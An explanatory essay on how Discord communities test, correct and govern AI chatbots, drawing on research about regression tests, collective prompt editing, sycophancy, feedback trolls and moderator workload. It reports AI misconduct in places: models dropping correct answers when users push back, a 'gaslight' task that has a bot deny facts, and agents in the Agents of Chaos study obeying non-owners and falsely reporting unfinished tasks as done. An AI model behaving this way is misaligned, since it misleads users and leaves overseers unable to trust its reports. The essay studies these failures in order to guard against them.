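Repairs take longer, and sometimes nobody in the community can make them. If the guide belongs to the game's developer, the operator can ask for a change and meanwhile remove the page from the bot's store. Removing it also takes away the page's useful information, so the bot may start guessing about the other topics it covered.

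A saved test question is a question with a required answer that the operator runs after each change to the bot. Here, the answer must name the Worlds folder and must not tell version 2 players to copy Saves. The test doesn't correct the bot, but it can show that a correction has stopped working. Suppose an update disables the correction entry, and it takes five weeks for someone to complain and for the operator to find out why. The bot makes 9 errors a week in that time instead of 2.7, or about 32 extra errors in total. A test on the day of the update could have prevented nearly all of them.

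The test needs several runs, because the bot was already right 40% of the time by luck. If the answers vary independently between runs, a bot with the old fault would pass five in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The runs should use different phrasings, for the same reason as before.

Kapa adds its customers' corrections to the questions its engineers use to test new versions of the system. This could stop a fault from returning when the company changes its software, but it can't warn a community about changes to its own documents.

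### What repetition does to readers

When an error keeps returning, people in the channel read it repeatedly, and people judge a statement as more likely to be true when they have seen it before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated that people rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement is higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

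That small effect often comes from a single repetition. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that perceived truth kept rising with the number of repetitions. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested 567 people immediately, after a day, after a week and after a month, and found the effect each time.

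A language model rarely words an answer the same way twice, but this variation probably doesn't protect readers from the effect of repetition. In the meta-analysis, reworded statements with the same meaning had at least as large an effect as exact repetitions, although only 16 of the 366 measurements involved rewording.

None of this research was about chatbots in community servers, and participants mostly rated statements whose truth they were unlikely to know. Someone who reads the answer about the Saves folder once and leaves has little exposure to repetition, but regulars may see it every week. The community depends on these regulars to recognise the error, yet the meta-analysis cites earlier studies in which the effect occurred even when people had the relevant knowledge.

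How someone marks an error seems to make a large difference. When participants learned that a statement was false, repeating it made them believe it less, on average, than a new statement. This reversal was strongest when they received explicit feedback after reading the statements. Simple labels and general warnings that some statements might be false had no reliable effect. The comparison between feedback and labels is tentative because it rests on only seven measurements for delayed feedback and five for labels. But it suggests that replying under the wrong answer to explain that the folder has changed would work better than adding a red cross or the standard notice that AI can make mistakes. If a moderator deletes the answer without comment, people who have already read it get no feedback.

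## Changing the bot's instructions by group testing and vote

Some mistakes, such as lecturing people for swearing at a game, come from a bot's instructions, so better documents can't fix them. Members may also disagree about what the instructions should be. Botender, a Discord system that Kuo and colleagues built, lets members write a bot's instructions together, test them on sample messages and vote on whether to use them.

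### Tasks, proposals and votes

Botender divides the bot's instructions into tasks, each with a trigger that describes when the bot should reply and an action that describes what the reply should be. When a message arrives, a language model picks the task whose trigger fits best, if any, and writes the reply using only that task's action, the message and the channel name. The bot displays the task's name with each reply, so a member who dislikes the reply knows which task to change.

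A change goes through these steps:

1. A member opens a proposal on Botender's website, usually with a first version of the trigger and action. The software announces it on Discord and opens a discussion thread.
2. The software generates five test cases. Each shows an invented message in one of the server's channels and the reply the bot would give.
3. Members mark the replies as good or bad. Voting on a case saves it, and the page counts how many cases have a majority for "good", a majority for "bad" or a tie.
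4. Members can edit the wording. Before saving an edit, they have to run a test that repeats the saved cases with the new wording and generates fresh ones, and they have to vote on at least one case.
5. Members vote on the proposal itself, again after rating at least one saved case. Once it has three upvotes, the default threshold, someone can press "Deploy" to change the live bot.

People must vote on cases, so they see what the bot would do before they approve it. But rating one case is enough to meet the requirement. Kuo and colleagues kept the requirement low to avoid discouraging people from editing.

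### From "inappropriate language" to a usable instruction

People tend to test an instruction on the message that led them to write it. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) cites earlier studies in which non-experts read too much into one successful trial and struggled to anticipate messages unlike their own. Botender's generator is meant to supply the kinds of messages they miss.

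It uses a language model at every step to look for ambiguous wording, overly narrow wording and unintended effects on the community. For each kind of problem, a detector picks out a risky phrase, and a generator writes a message that might expose the problem. The bot replies, and an evaluator discards the case unless the result clearly shows the problem. A selector then picks the five most thought-provoking cases from all three searches.

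Suppose a moderator of the building-game server proposes the trigger "when someone uses inappropriate language" and the action "remind them of the rules". Kuo and colleagues give "inappropriate language" as an example of an ambiguous phrase, but the rest of this example is invented. The detector marks the phrase because it could cover swearing, insults or both. The generator writes a bug report, "this damn update ate my world", and the bot replies with a reminder of the rules. Four members vote and split evenly. They discuss it in the thread and agree that people may swear at the game.

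Someone then replaces the phrase with a list of ten banned words. The bot now ignores the bug report, but when the group checks whether the wording is too narrow, it finds that the bot also ignores "nobody here wants you, just uninstall", which contains none of the ten words. Two more edits follow.

| Trigger | "this damn update ate my world" | "nobody here wants you, just uninstall" |
|---|---|---|
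| When someone uses inappropriate language | Reminder | Not yet tested |
| When someone uses one of these ten words | No reply | No reply |
| When someone is hostile | Reminder | Reminder |
| When a message insults or demeans another member; swearing at the game doesn't count | No reply | Reminder |

When members look for unintended effects, they consider whether a task might discourage contributions, weaken people's commitment, seem unfair or drive newcomers away. In this example, they find a case where a newcomer's first message teases a friend and the bot scolds the newcomer in public. They change the action to a short, friendly note, three of them vote for the proposal, and someone deploys it.

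The generator can point out a vague word, but nobody has to replace it, and real groups don't always do so. In Kuo and colleagues' field study, a research lab deployed a task with the trigger "If someone says something offensive or inappropriate". The members may have been happy to leave the judgement to the model, since the action was only a gentle reminder.

### Why a fix can break something else

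The trigger "when someone is hostile" fixed one case but broke another that had been working, which programmers call a regression. Rerunning saved cases to catch regressions, as with the test question about the Worlds folder, is called regression testing. Without the saved bug report, the members would probably have seen only that the bot now detected the insult.

Changing one instruction can make the bot worse at following others, because the model interprets them as a whole. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow requirements for jobs such as giving travel advice. Models met a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average. When the instructions contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, so a typical answer missed about three. Some requirements conflicted, but others were met less often without any obvious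 conflict. Newer models can probably follow longer lists, but a community's list will also grow if it adds a line after every complaint.

A model update can also remove behaviour that the instructions never asked for. Yang and colleagues found that, without instructions to make answers easy to skim, one version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to do so than the version before it. Across the updates they studied, large drops were nearly twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A bot that has always been polite without being told to be could therefore become less polite after an update.

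*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) points out that companies often update their models silently. Botender reruns saved cases when someone tests an edit, so an update could break a task unnoticed if nobody is editing it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends also running a fixed set of tests automatically whenever the model changes. Volunteers may not hear about a model update, so they could also run the tests once a month.

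An obvious fix can make the problem worse. Cho (2026), in *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor*, describes a chatbot that questions physics students without revealing whether their answers are right, so it mustn't praise them. When Cho gave it a list of forbidden praise phrases, it praised more. Cho then replaced the list with a few permitted openings and the principle that replies to right and wrong answers should be indistinguishable. In a test of the new version, none of the 16 replies contained praise. Some other faults came back after Cho had fixed them. All the students were scripts Cho wrote, so this is weak evidence about real conversations. But a moderator who wants a bot to stop lecturing might do better to describe the note it should write than to list phrases to avoid.

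Botender limits some of this interference, because each reply depends on only one task's action. But a message can still match more than one task's trigger. The hackathon club in the field study deployed one task that answers questions about hackathons with links and information, and another that refers questions about its own hackathon to the organisers. A question about the club's hackathon fits both, so whether the bot or a person answers it depends on which task the model chooses. Participants had asked for a way to find conflicts between tasks, and Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the generator doesn't look for them.

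A saved case can fail by chance, because the model's replies vary. If each of 20 saved cases independently passes 95% of the time, at least one will fail in about 64% of reruns even if nothing has changed (1 − 0.95^20). *CASPER* (2026) takes up a proposal by Ma and colleagues to judge groups of similar cases instead of single ones. For example, the game server could save five messages in which people swear at the game. With the same 5% failure rate, three or more of the five would fail by chance only about once in a thousand reruns, so three failures would be good evidence that an edit had broken something.

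### The test of the generator

Kuo and colleagues tested the generator with 90 people who had experience with online groups. Each participant read one of nine bot instructions and rated ten cases without knowing where they came from. Botender generated five of the cases, and a language model given only a simple request for test cases wrote the other five.

Participants gave Botender's cases higher ratings than the ordinary cases for revealing ways to improve the instructions (a mean of 4.1 against 3.5) and for showing bot replies that people might disagree were appropriate (3.9 against 3.2). The differences in ratings of individual cases were small, but most participants thought Botender's set as a whole revealed more problems.

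The comparison favoured Botender in two ways. The researchers chose the nine instructions to contain the kinds of problem Botender searches for, three of each, so it may find less in a well-written instruction. Botender also picked its five cases from a larger pool, while the ordinary method used the first five it generated, so some of Botender's advantage could come from this selection rather than from its three searches. Nobody rewrote the instructions afterwards to see whether the bot improved.

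### Five days in six servers

For the field study, 31 people used Botender for five days in six real Discord servers.

| Server | Members | Participants | Deployed tasks | Saved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 18 | 166 |
| Fans of an indie band | 17 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Research lab | 27 | 6 | 10 | 204 |
| People who share an interest in gaming | 50 | 6 | 17 | 183 |
| Friends who socialise and play games | 66 | 5 | 16 | 165 |
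| Student hackathon club | 429 | 6 | 4 | 68 |

Together they made 137 proposals, deployed 69 tasks and saved 800 cases. Many tasks were jokes or greetings, such as one that answered angry messages in the voice of a cowboy calming his horse. Others gave out a room number or a link to band merchandise.

These totals are weak evidence of how much volunteers would do unprompted. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks. The band's fans and the hackathon club each deployed exactly three of their own, plus the greeting that comes with Botender. A vote was enough to save a case, and the software required such a vote before an edit or a vote to deploy.

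The evidence that the cases influenced the wording is better. Participants said 59% of their edits responded to specific cases and 37% to general issues. The generator produced 95% of the saved cases. Participants rated the cases 6.3 out of 7 for revealing improvements and 5.5 for revealing differences of opinion. All but one wanted to keep using Botender. The exception was an administrator who wanted to be able to remove a task without other people's votes.

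However, the ratings came from the people who had written the tasks. The results also affected the other 563 members of the six servers, but the study doesn't report what they thought. It also didn't measure whether the bot's statements were true or whether errors returned after someone had fixed them, and five days would have been too short to learn much about returning errors.

Two of the deployed tasks raise some concern about accuracy. A gaming group's "fact check" task told the bot to say whether a piece of information was true, but Kuo and colleagues had left out internet search because it slowed the generator, so the bot had to rely on what the model had learned in training. Another task asked for a summary of the previous day's messages, but the bot sees only one message at a time, so it could only decline or make something up.

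The generator may hide such problems. Its evaluator rejects cases that assume abilities the bot lacks, which could remove the cases that would expose a missing memory. The selector is instructed to focus on how thought-provoking a case is, not on whether the reply is correct. That makes sense for starting discussions about behaviour, but members who see five interesting cases could easily conclude that they have also checked the bot's facts.

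### Other ways for a group to shape a bot

Kuo and colleagues describe simpler arrangements. Koala, a chatbot for group discussions on Slack, has four ready-made settings, including one for how readily it joins in. Members can change these quickly without the risk of writing faulty instructions, but they can't tell Koala to tolerate swearing at the game. PromptHive lets mathematics teachers share the prompts they use to generate homework hints, and colleagues can copy and refine them. Teachers who disagree can each keep their own version, but members of a chat server have to share one bot.

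Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used public votes to shape the model itself. According to *C3AI* (2025), members of the public voted on general guidelines for AI behaviour, and the researchers selected guidelines based on the votes, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on them. *C3AI* notes that nobody had yet investigated how well such a model follows any particular principle. Botender's voters, by contrast, see actual replies before they decide, and they can change the bot again the next day without training a model.

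### What a vote can settle

A vote is a good way to decide whether the bot should answer angry members like a cowboy, because the right choice depends only on what members want and how the reply affects them. The same is true of how often the bot should join in, or whether people may swear at the game. A split vote on one of these questions is useful because it shows that the community has a disagreement to discuss.

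Even on these questions, the majority can be unfair to others. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes this point about the collective constitution, which applies the principles most participants chose to everyone. In a chat server, the people who enjoy a joke may outvote the person it is about. The five friends in the smallest server deployed a task called "gaslight", which tells the bot to deny facts and call upset users irrational. One participant said the group had hesitated after seeing the replies. This may be harmless among five people who all know the joke, but a newcomer to a large server wouldn't know that the bot had been told to mislead them.

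Some arguments about norms also depend on facts. For example, members who disagree about whether public reminders drive newcomers away could learn more by counting how many newcomers post again than by voting.

A vote on a question of fact records only what people believe. One group wrote a task that gave the opening hours of a shop in the farming game Stardew Valley, including that it is closed on Mondays. If the members had got the day wrong, three upvotes would still have deployed the task, and the bot would have repeated the mistake to everyone who asked. The members could have caught such a mistake by checking the game.

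A fixed threshold also becomes easier to reach as more people vote. Suppose each voter independently has a 30% chance of upvoting a plausible but false instruction. The instruction gets three or more upvotes about 26% of the time with six voters, and about 96% of the time with 20. Requiring 11 of the 20 would reduce this to under 2%, but only because most voters in this example doubt the instruction. If each voter instead had a 70% chance of upvoting a more convincing falsehood, it would get those 11 votes about 95% of the time. Majority voting is therefore least useful against convincing errors, which most need correcting.

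Voting can also make members think they have corrected the bot. One participant expected a thumbs-down to teach the bot a different response, but the vote had no effect until someone rewrote the instructions.

Members can still usefully vote on how the bot should handle facts. They could require it to answer questions about moving worlds only from the official guide, or to send every health question to a person. Each saved test question needs the required answer and a link to its source, so that members can check the facts. A member who finds that the answer doesn't match the source should be able to stop a deployment, even if three others have already approved it.

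## Who is allowed to correct the bot, and false corrections

In Botender, three upvotes are enough to deploy a false instruction. With some other bots, one person with the right permission can save a correction that the bot will use for everyone. If a community gives this permission to more people, they will catch more errors but also let in more false corrections.

### What a false correction costs

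In the building-game server, the true correction entry about moving worlds prevented 6.3 of the bot's 9 wrong answers a week. Now suppose someone saves a false entry about another question that members ask 15 times a week, and that the bot had always answered correctly. If the entry also comes up for 70% of the phrasings and the model follows it, it adds 15 × 0.7, or 10.5, wrong answers a week. If a member's corrections are true with probability p, their entries do more good than harm when

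p × 6.3 > (1 − p) × 10.5,

which means that p has to be above 0.625.

Honest people can fall short of that. In the earlier experiment with multiple-choice questions, participants who disagreed with the language model were right only a third of the time. But those participants had little specialist knowledge. Someone who corrects a bot about a game they play every day is probably right much more often.

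The calculation assumes that true and false entries last equally long. If the operator reads the new entries once a week and deletes the false ones, while the true ones stay for a year, the break-even point drops to about 3%. So how quickly someone removes false entries can matter more than who is allowed to write them. This doesn't hold for dangerous advice, since deleting the entry won't restore the worlds of a player who has already wiped the wrong folder. It also doesn't hold if there are so many false entries that the operator gives up reading them.

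### Any member, a trusted role, moderators or the operator

| Who can save a correction | Speed | Coverage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member | Minutes, if someone who knows the answer is online | Every subject that any member knows | Jokes, grudges and honest mistakes go straight into the store |
| Members with a trusted role | Usually hours | The subjects those members know | People rely on the role and don't check the entry |
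| Moderators | Usually hours | Whatever they happen to read | They may not know the subject |
| Operator only | Often days | Whatever people report or the log shows | Errors stay up for longer, and nobody checks the operator |

Mava, a company that sells support bots for Discord, offers a version of the trusted role. If its bot can't answer a question, the software can automatically add approved members' replies to the bot's knowledge store. This is a quick way to record facts that members knew but hadn't written down. But the community approves each member once, rather than approving each reply, so an approved member who is tired, joking or out of date can add a false entry. Mava recommends reviewing the bot's answers regularly but gives no figures on the accuracy of the stored replies.

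The feature also starts from questions the bot couldn't answer, so it misses the ones the bot answered confidently but wrongly. A community that relies on this feature alone will fill gaps in the bot's knowledge but leave its most persuasive mistakes uncorrected.

A community can let anyone propose a correction and have a trusted member approve it, which gives most of the coverage of open correction with less of the risk. The proposal should include a link or screenshot so that the approver can check the fact instead of judging the person. Approval takes time, and the bot keeps giving the old answer until then. If a wrong answer could do serious damage, the bot could send people to the help channel while a proposal is pending. A false proposal would then cause only some inconvenience, although a troll could use this rule to stop the bot from answering anything.

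### When the bot gives in to a user who is wrong

Restricting who can save an entry doesn't stop false corrections inside a conversation. A user may wrongly tell the bot that it made a mistake, and the bot may apologise and adopt the user's answer. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a mistaken user "sycophancy".

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured sycophancy on multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly by themselves. When the question came with a sentence naming a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B", models trained as assistants switched to that option 12% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, the models switched 61% to 100% of the time.

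The researchers analyse this using two quantities, the lead and the push. The lead measures how much more probable the model's own answer is than the suggested one, as the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that lead, and the model can only switch to the suggested answer if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a model gives Worlds a probability of 0.8 and Saves 0.1, its lead is ln 0.8 − ln 0.1, or about 2.1, so a push of 3 would change its answer to Saves but a push of 1 would not.

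When the claim came with the question, the push varied much less than the lead, so a large lead usually protected the right answer. In conversation, this protection mostly disappeared. On the fifth of questions where each assistant's lead was largest, OLMo-2 dropped every right answer, and the Llama 3.1 and Mistral assistants dropped nearly all of them. This weakness isn't inevitable, since the Qwen2.5 assistant dropped only about a quarter.

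Models also dropped correct answers when the user objected without offering an alternative. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the released assistants abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. The same models mostly kept their answers before they were trained to be assistants rather than text predictors, so that training seems to cause the behaviour.

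*Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenging a model without giving evidence made correct answers wrong, but neither challenging it nor asking again fixed wrong answers. A member who suspects an error should therefore give the bot a source or ask a person, rather than ask the bot "are you sure?"

The test models gave little weight to warnings about who was speaking. Yao and colleagues attributed some claims to a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". The assistants discounted such a claim only slightly, compared with a sentence that mentioned the option without endorsing it. A user who insisted moved the models more than a professor who gave an answer without insisting. In a chat server, this favours the most stubborn members. Operators also can't expect much from adding "this member is often wrong" to the text the model receives.

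These were mostly small models, with 7 or 8 billion weights, and they answered with a single letter and no reasoning. Larger and newer models vary a great deal. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models on questions about images, one model had a sycophancy rate of about 96% on one set of questions and about 1% on another. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models wrong answers with reasons attached, including some that another model had produced. Gemini 3 Flash held up best. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the top performers without the misleading reasons but were highly vulnerable to them. This test is much like a member pasting in another chatbot's wrong answer with its explanation.

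A bot is also more likely to accept a false correction if the user repeats it. All three models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) were more sycophantic after a user expressed a wrong opinion over several rounds than after one round.

Because results differ so much, operators should test their own bot. They can adapt the procedure in *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), which studied medical claims, by asking the bot questions with known answers, keeping only the answers it gets right, and replying to each with a plausible falsehood to see whether it changes its answer. Since the bot's first answer was correct in every case kept, any switch to the falsehood is a failure.

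Telling the model not to give in when users object may help a little. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), such an instruction raised Qwen's share of correct answers by up to 7.2 percentage points in tests involving users' false beliefs. It might work better to change what the model sees after an objection. The program could start a new conversation and ask the original question again, leaving out the user's claim but including any page the user linked to. The model would then answer from the evidence without seeing the objection.

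### When a false correction enters the store

A bot that gives in to a false correction misleads the person who pushed it and anyone who reads the thread later. Once the false correction is in the store, the bot can also repeat it to people who never saw that conversation. The software applies false entries as effectively as true ones. In the experiment where models almost always adopted an answer supplied with the question, the supplied answers were made up.

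People who write false entries may mean well. A player who still has version 1 sees the bot recommend the Worlds folder, looks at their own computer, finds a Saves folder and corrects the bot. The entry is right for their version but wrong for almost everyone else. Requiring a version number in every entry would expose the misunderstanding.

If the bot cites its sources, it can also cite a false entry to support a wrong answer. Readers may mistake the entry for documentation unless the link makes clear that a member wrote it.

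Storing the author, date and evidence with each entry makes false entries easier to remove, because an operator who finds one can check the others by the same person. It also helps to run the saved test questions whenever someone adds an entry, not just after software updates. The version 1 player's correction would then make the question about the Worlds folder fail at once, and the operator could look at the evidence for both answers.

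### Tay and the Twitch bot

Some earlier chatbots learned from anyone who talked to them, so correcting them required no separate permission. Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Tay was supposed to get smarter the more people talked to it. Two days after the launch, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for Tay's "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

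Seering, Luria and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes a Village*, argue that the main fault was the design's premise, not the technology. They point out that few parents would want all of Twitter to raise their child, and that a chatbot that learns from people might do better in a community with established norms. They tested this in the summer of 2019 with BabyBot, which "grew up" over three weeks in the chat of a channel on the livestreaming site Twitch. The channel typically had 10 to 30 viewers at a time.

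BabyBot learned only from the channel's own messages. It produced sentences with a Markov chain, a simple method that picks each word according to which words followed the previous ones in those messages. The researchers kept the program from learning from any message that contained a banned word, and one of them watched the bot whenever it was running and could shut it down. The chat was slow enough for the researchers to remove messages by hand or restore ones that the filter had wrongly blocked.

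Over the three weeks, 46 people posted 5,716 messages, and 18 of them interacted with the bot directly. Nobody posted anything particularly racist, sexist or homophobic, and the researchers never had to shut the bot down. One member became notorious for teaching it the wrong things, such as a love of vodka. Others jokingly blamed that member for ruining the bot and tried to "un-teach" it by modelling good manners. People who lied in answer to the bot's questions were often told off.

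The bot used a Markov chain, so this un-teaching could dilute the bad messages with new ones but not erase them. Only the researchers could delete what the bot had learned.

The experiment is encouraging for small groups where people know each other, but these members knew they were in a study, and a researcher was always present. BabyBot was also meant to amuse people, and its nonsense often started conversations, whereas a support bot's plausible nonsense can cause someone to lose their saved worlds. Seering and colleagues acknowledge that removing messages by hand wouldn't have worked in an open environment the size of Twitter.

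### Separating helpers from trolls

Meta faced the larger version of the problem in August 2022, when it opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in the United States and planned to improve it with users' feedback. Ju and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of learning from a mixture of helpers and trolls. One of their methods judges users by their whole record instead of judging each piece of feedback separately. It works like this:

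1. The researchers divide the feedback into parts and set one part aside. They train a classifier, a program that sorts messages into good and bad, on the rest.
2. The classifier labels the messages in the part they set aside. They repeat this until every part has had its turn.
3. For each user, they count how often that person's labels differ from the classifier's.
4. They discard all the feedback from users who differ too often, and train a new classifier on what remains.

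This amounts to giving each user a weight of one or zero. One odd label is weak evidence against a user, since anyone can make a mistake or hold an unusual opinion, but someone who disagrees with the general pattern fifty times is probably careless or malicious. The method depends on having enough honest users to set that pattern.

Ju and colleagues compared several methods on SafetyMix, a benchmark they built to test how well a program can learn to tell safe from toxic language when some of the users teaching it are trolls. Methods that judge each user's feedback as a whole worked best in a variety of settings, but a troll who gives honest feedback most of the time could still go undetected.

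Removing unreliable users from public feedback helped only a little. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3 that Meta trained on data from the public demonstration. The researchers compared classifiers trained on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users with classifiers trained on 22,928 labels from paid reviewers.

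| Feedback used to train the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, with unreliable users removed | 82.0% |
| Paid reviewers' labels | 88.8% |
| Paid reviewers' labels and the filtered ratings | 89.2% |

Labels from people whose job was to check carefully helped far more than filtering the public's ratings, even though there were only a quarter as many. Filtering may have helped so little because trolls weren't the main cause of bad feedback. Reviewers judged 45.8% of the messages users had flagged as inappropriate to be good, and 53.2% of those flagged as nonsensical. For all disliked messages, the paper's figures imply about half, compared with 21% in Meta's earlier check. The rates were fairly similar in ordinary conversations and very abusive ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback may be genuine even when the conversation is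 hostile. Removing trolls can't fix the problem that people disagree about what makes a good reply.

Human evaluators rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's responses as good, compared with 85.3% for its predecessor. But the researchers got little benefit from training directly on users' ratings. They gained more by judging the bot's messages with a classifier that had also learned from the paid reviewers' labels. A community could similarly have a few knowledgeable members carefully check a sample of corrections, then use the results to decide whose other corrections to trust.

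### Three new accounts against one trusted member

A community could also give each member's corrections a weight between zero and one. Suppose three new accounts tell the bot that worlds are in the Saves folder, and one established member says they are in the Worlds folder. A simple vote would favor the wrong answer three to one.

The program instead uses each person's record of past corrections. The established member has been right in 27 of 30, which gives odds of 9 to 1. The new accounts have no record, so the program treats each as if it had been right three times out of five, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and the four people judge independently, their odds multiply. The three accounts' combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, against the member's 9 to 1. The chance that the member is right is 9/(9 + 3.4), or about 73%, and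 the bot keeps the right answer.

Six new accounts would outweigh the member, because 1.5⁶ is about 11.4, and one person can open six accounts. The program could instead start new accounts at odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by one changes nothing, so new members would have no influence until somebody had checked some of their corrections.

Even with the more generous starting odds, the system can reject a correction from a newcomer who is right. For example, version 3 of the game comes out and moves worlds to a folder called Profiles. A newcomer who installed it yesterday corrects the bot, but the established member hasn't updated yet and says the folder is still Worlds. The program calculates the newcomer's chance of being right as 1.5/(1.5 + 9), or about 14%, and rejects the correction.

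The problem gets worse if the program treats the answer it kept as the truth when it updates people's records. The newcomer's record falls from three out of five to three out of six, which gives them no weight. A second rejection lowers it to three out of seven, which is below half, so the program would count this person's support for an answer as evidence against it. The established member's record improves with each mistake. The newcomer may never find out why the bot ignores them, and may leave, as new contributors to Wikipedia did when bots undid their edits.

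The BlenderBot filter has a similar weakness, because it measures a user's reliability by agreement with a pattern that the other users set. A community can reduce the problem by updating records only after someone has checked the answer against the game or its release notes. It can also let evidence override records, so that a person reviews any dispute that includes a screenshot of the Profiles folder, whatever the odds are. Records from before a new version should probably count for less, since someone who knew the old game well may not know what has changed. The operator can also read a few rejected corrections each week to find out whom the system has wrongly ignored.

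### Enforcing correction rights

Instructing the bot to "accept corrections only from moderators" may not be enough to enforce the rule. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers interacted with AI agents through Discord and email, often trying to make them fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 and could use software tools. They sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners, and in several cases they reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished.

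The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often they would happen in an ordinary server. Its agents had much more access than a support bot needs, and some attempts to cause failures did not work. Still, it is safer not to let the language model decide who has permission. Ordinary software can check the account's Discord role before writing anything to the store, and reject changes from unauthorised members however persuasive they are.

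The false reports of finished work matter for authorised members too. A bot that replies "Thanks, I've saved that correction" may not have saved anything. The member can check by looking for the entry in the store, or by having someone else ask the question in a new conversation.

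## The work volunteers must do, and when to restrict the bot

Reviewing drafts, reading logs, running test questions and approving corrections all take time, and in most community servers volunteers have to fit this work around their ordinary moderating. The best measurements of how much time volunteers spend come from Reddit.

### How much time moderators give

*Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work* (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022) uses private moderation logs from 126 Reddit communities, covering over 800,000 actions by more than 900 people. The logs show only when each action ended, so the researchers estimated how long it took. If the same moderator's previous action had ended no more than a minute earlier, they used the time between the two. Otherwise, they used that moderator's typical time for that kind of action. Scaled up to all of Reddit, the estimate was at least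 466 hours of moderation a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median rate that American freelancers advertised for similar work, this time was worth $3.4 million a year.

The 466 hours a day average less than 80 seconds for each of the roughly 21,500 active moderators, but the work is unevenly spread. In the sample, the median moderator spent 10 seconds a day on logged actions, while the busiest tenth spent between 3 and 40 minutes and did 68% of the work. A server with twenty moderators may therefore have only two or three who would regularly check a bot's answers. The true hours are higher because the logs leave out messages to members and discussions among moderators, which would make up most of a dispute about a chatbot's answer.

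In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) writes that moderators do "profoundly un-fun" work because online communities matter. She studies these communities and moderates AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer questions about history. Her team used to judge whether a writer had expertise, and because of generative AI they now also have to judge whether a person wrote the answer. They have sometimes banned real people by mistake, and she has seen some of them withdraw from the community. This is one moderator's opinion piece, but it suggests that recruiting volunteers to supervise a bot could be difficult, because people who joined to talk with other people about a game may not want to spend their evenings correcting a bot's answers.

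Lack of time is only one reason moderators leave. *Why do volunteer content moderators quit?* reports a survey about volunteers who gave up moderating Facebook groups and Reddit communities. Their distress also came from struggles with other moderators and harmful behaviour by team leaders. *The Gray Area* (2026) adds that members often contest moderators' decisions and that platforms give moderators little support. A chatbot could easily become another source of conflict, especially if one moderator set it up and another has to correct its mistakes.

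### Whether bots reduce the work

In the same Reddit logs, bots performed 73% of the 25,812 actions in an average day, and people performed the rest (Li, Hecht and Chancellor, 2022, *All That's Happening behind the Scenes*). These bots were mostly programs such as AutoModerator, and the logs date from years before chatbots became common.

| Action | By people, per day | By bots, per day |
|---|---|---|
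| Remove a comment or mark it as spam | 1,477 | 4,508 |
| Remove a post or mark it as spam | 821 | 2,714 |
| Approve a comment or post | 2,176 | 218 |
| Ignore a report | 334 | 6 |
| Ban or unban someone | 220 | 20 |

Bots removed most of the posts that were taken down, but people made nearly all of the approvals. AutoModerator removes many posts as soon as they appear, so some of these approvals presumably restored posts it had removed by mistake. Bots seem to have taken over the repetitive work and left people with the decisions, including decisions about the bots' mistakes. The logs can't show how much work people would have had without the bots.

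Comparing servers with and without bots wouldn't settle this either. *Who Uses Bots?* (2020) found strong evidence that larger communities use user-built bots more, and larger communities also have more to moderate. *Challenges and Adaptations to Technological Change in Online Communities*, a thesis based partly on 14 interviews with moderators, reports that user-built bots were particularly important in communities struggling with their size. A busy server with several bots may still have less moderation work than it would without them.

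A four-month experiment with AppealMod, a program for handling ban appeals, provides better evidence that automation can save time. In a Reddit community with over 29 million users, the program asked banned users for more information before a moderator saw their appeal, and many insincere users gave up. Moderators viewed 30% of the appeals and less than 10% of the abusive ones, yet they granted about as many as they did in a control group. A support bot could similarly ask for the game version and the error message before passing a question to a person. That would save the person time without generating any claims for them to check.

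AppealMod also left every decision to the moderators, as they had asked. *Altruism as Infrastructure* (2026) cites interviews with 26 Facebook group moderators who cared more about keeping the final decision than about an automated tool's accuracy. A more accurate bot may not satisfy volunteers if they can't overrule it.

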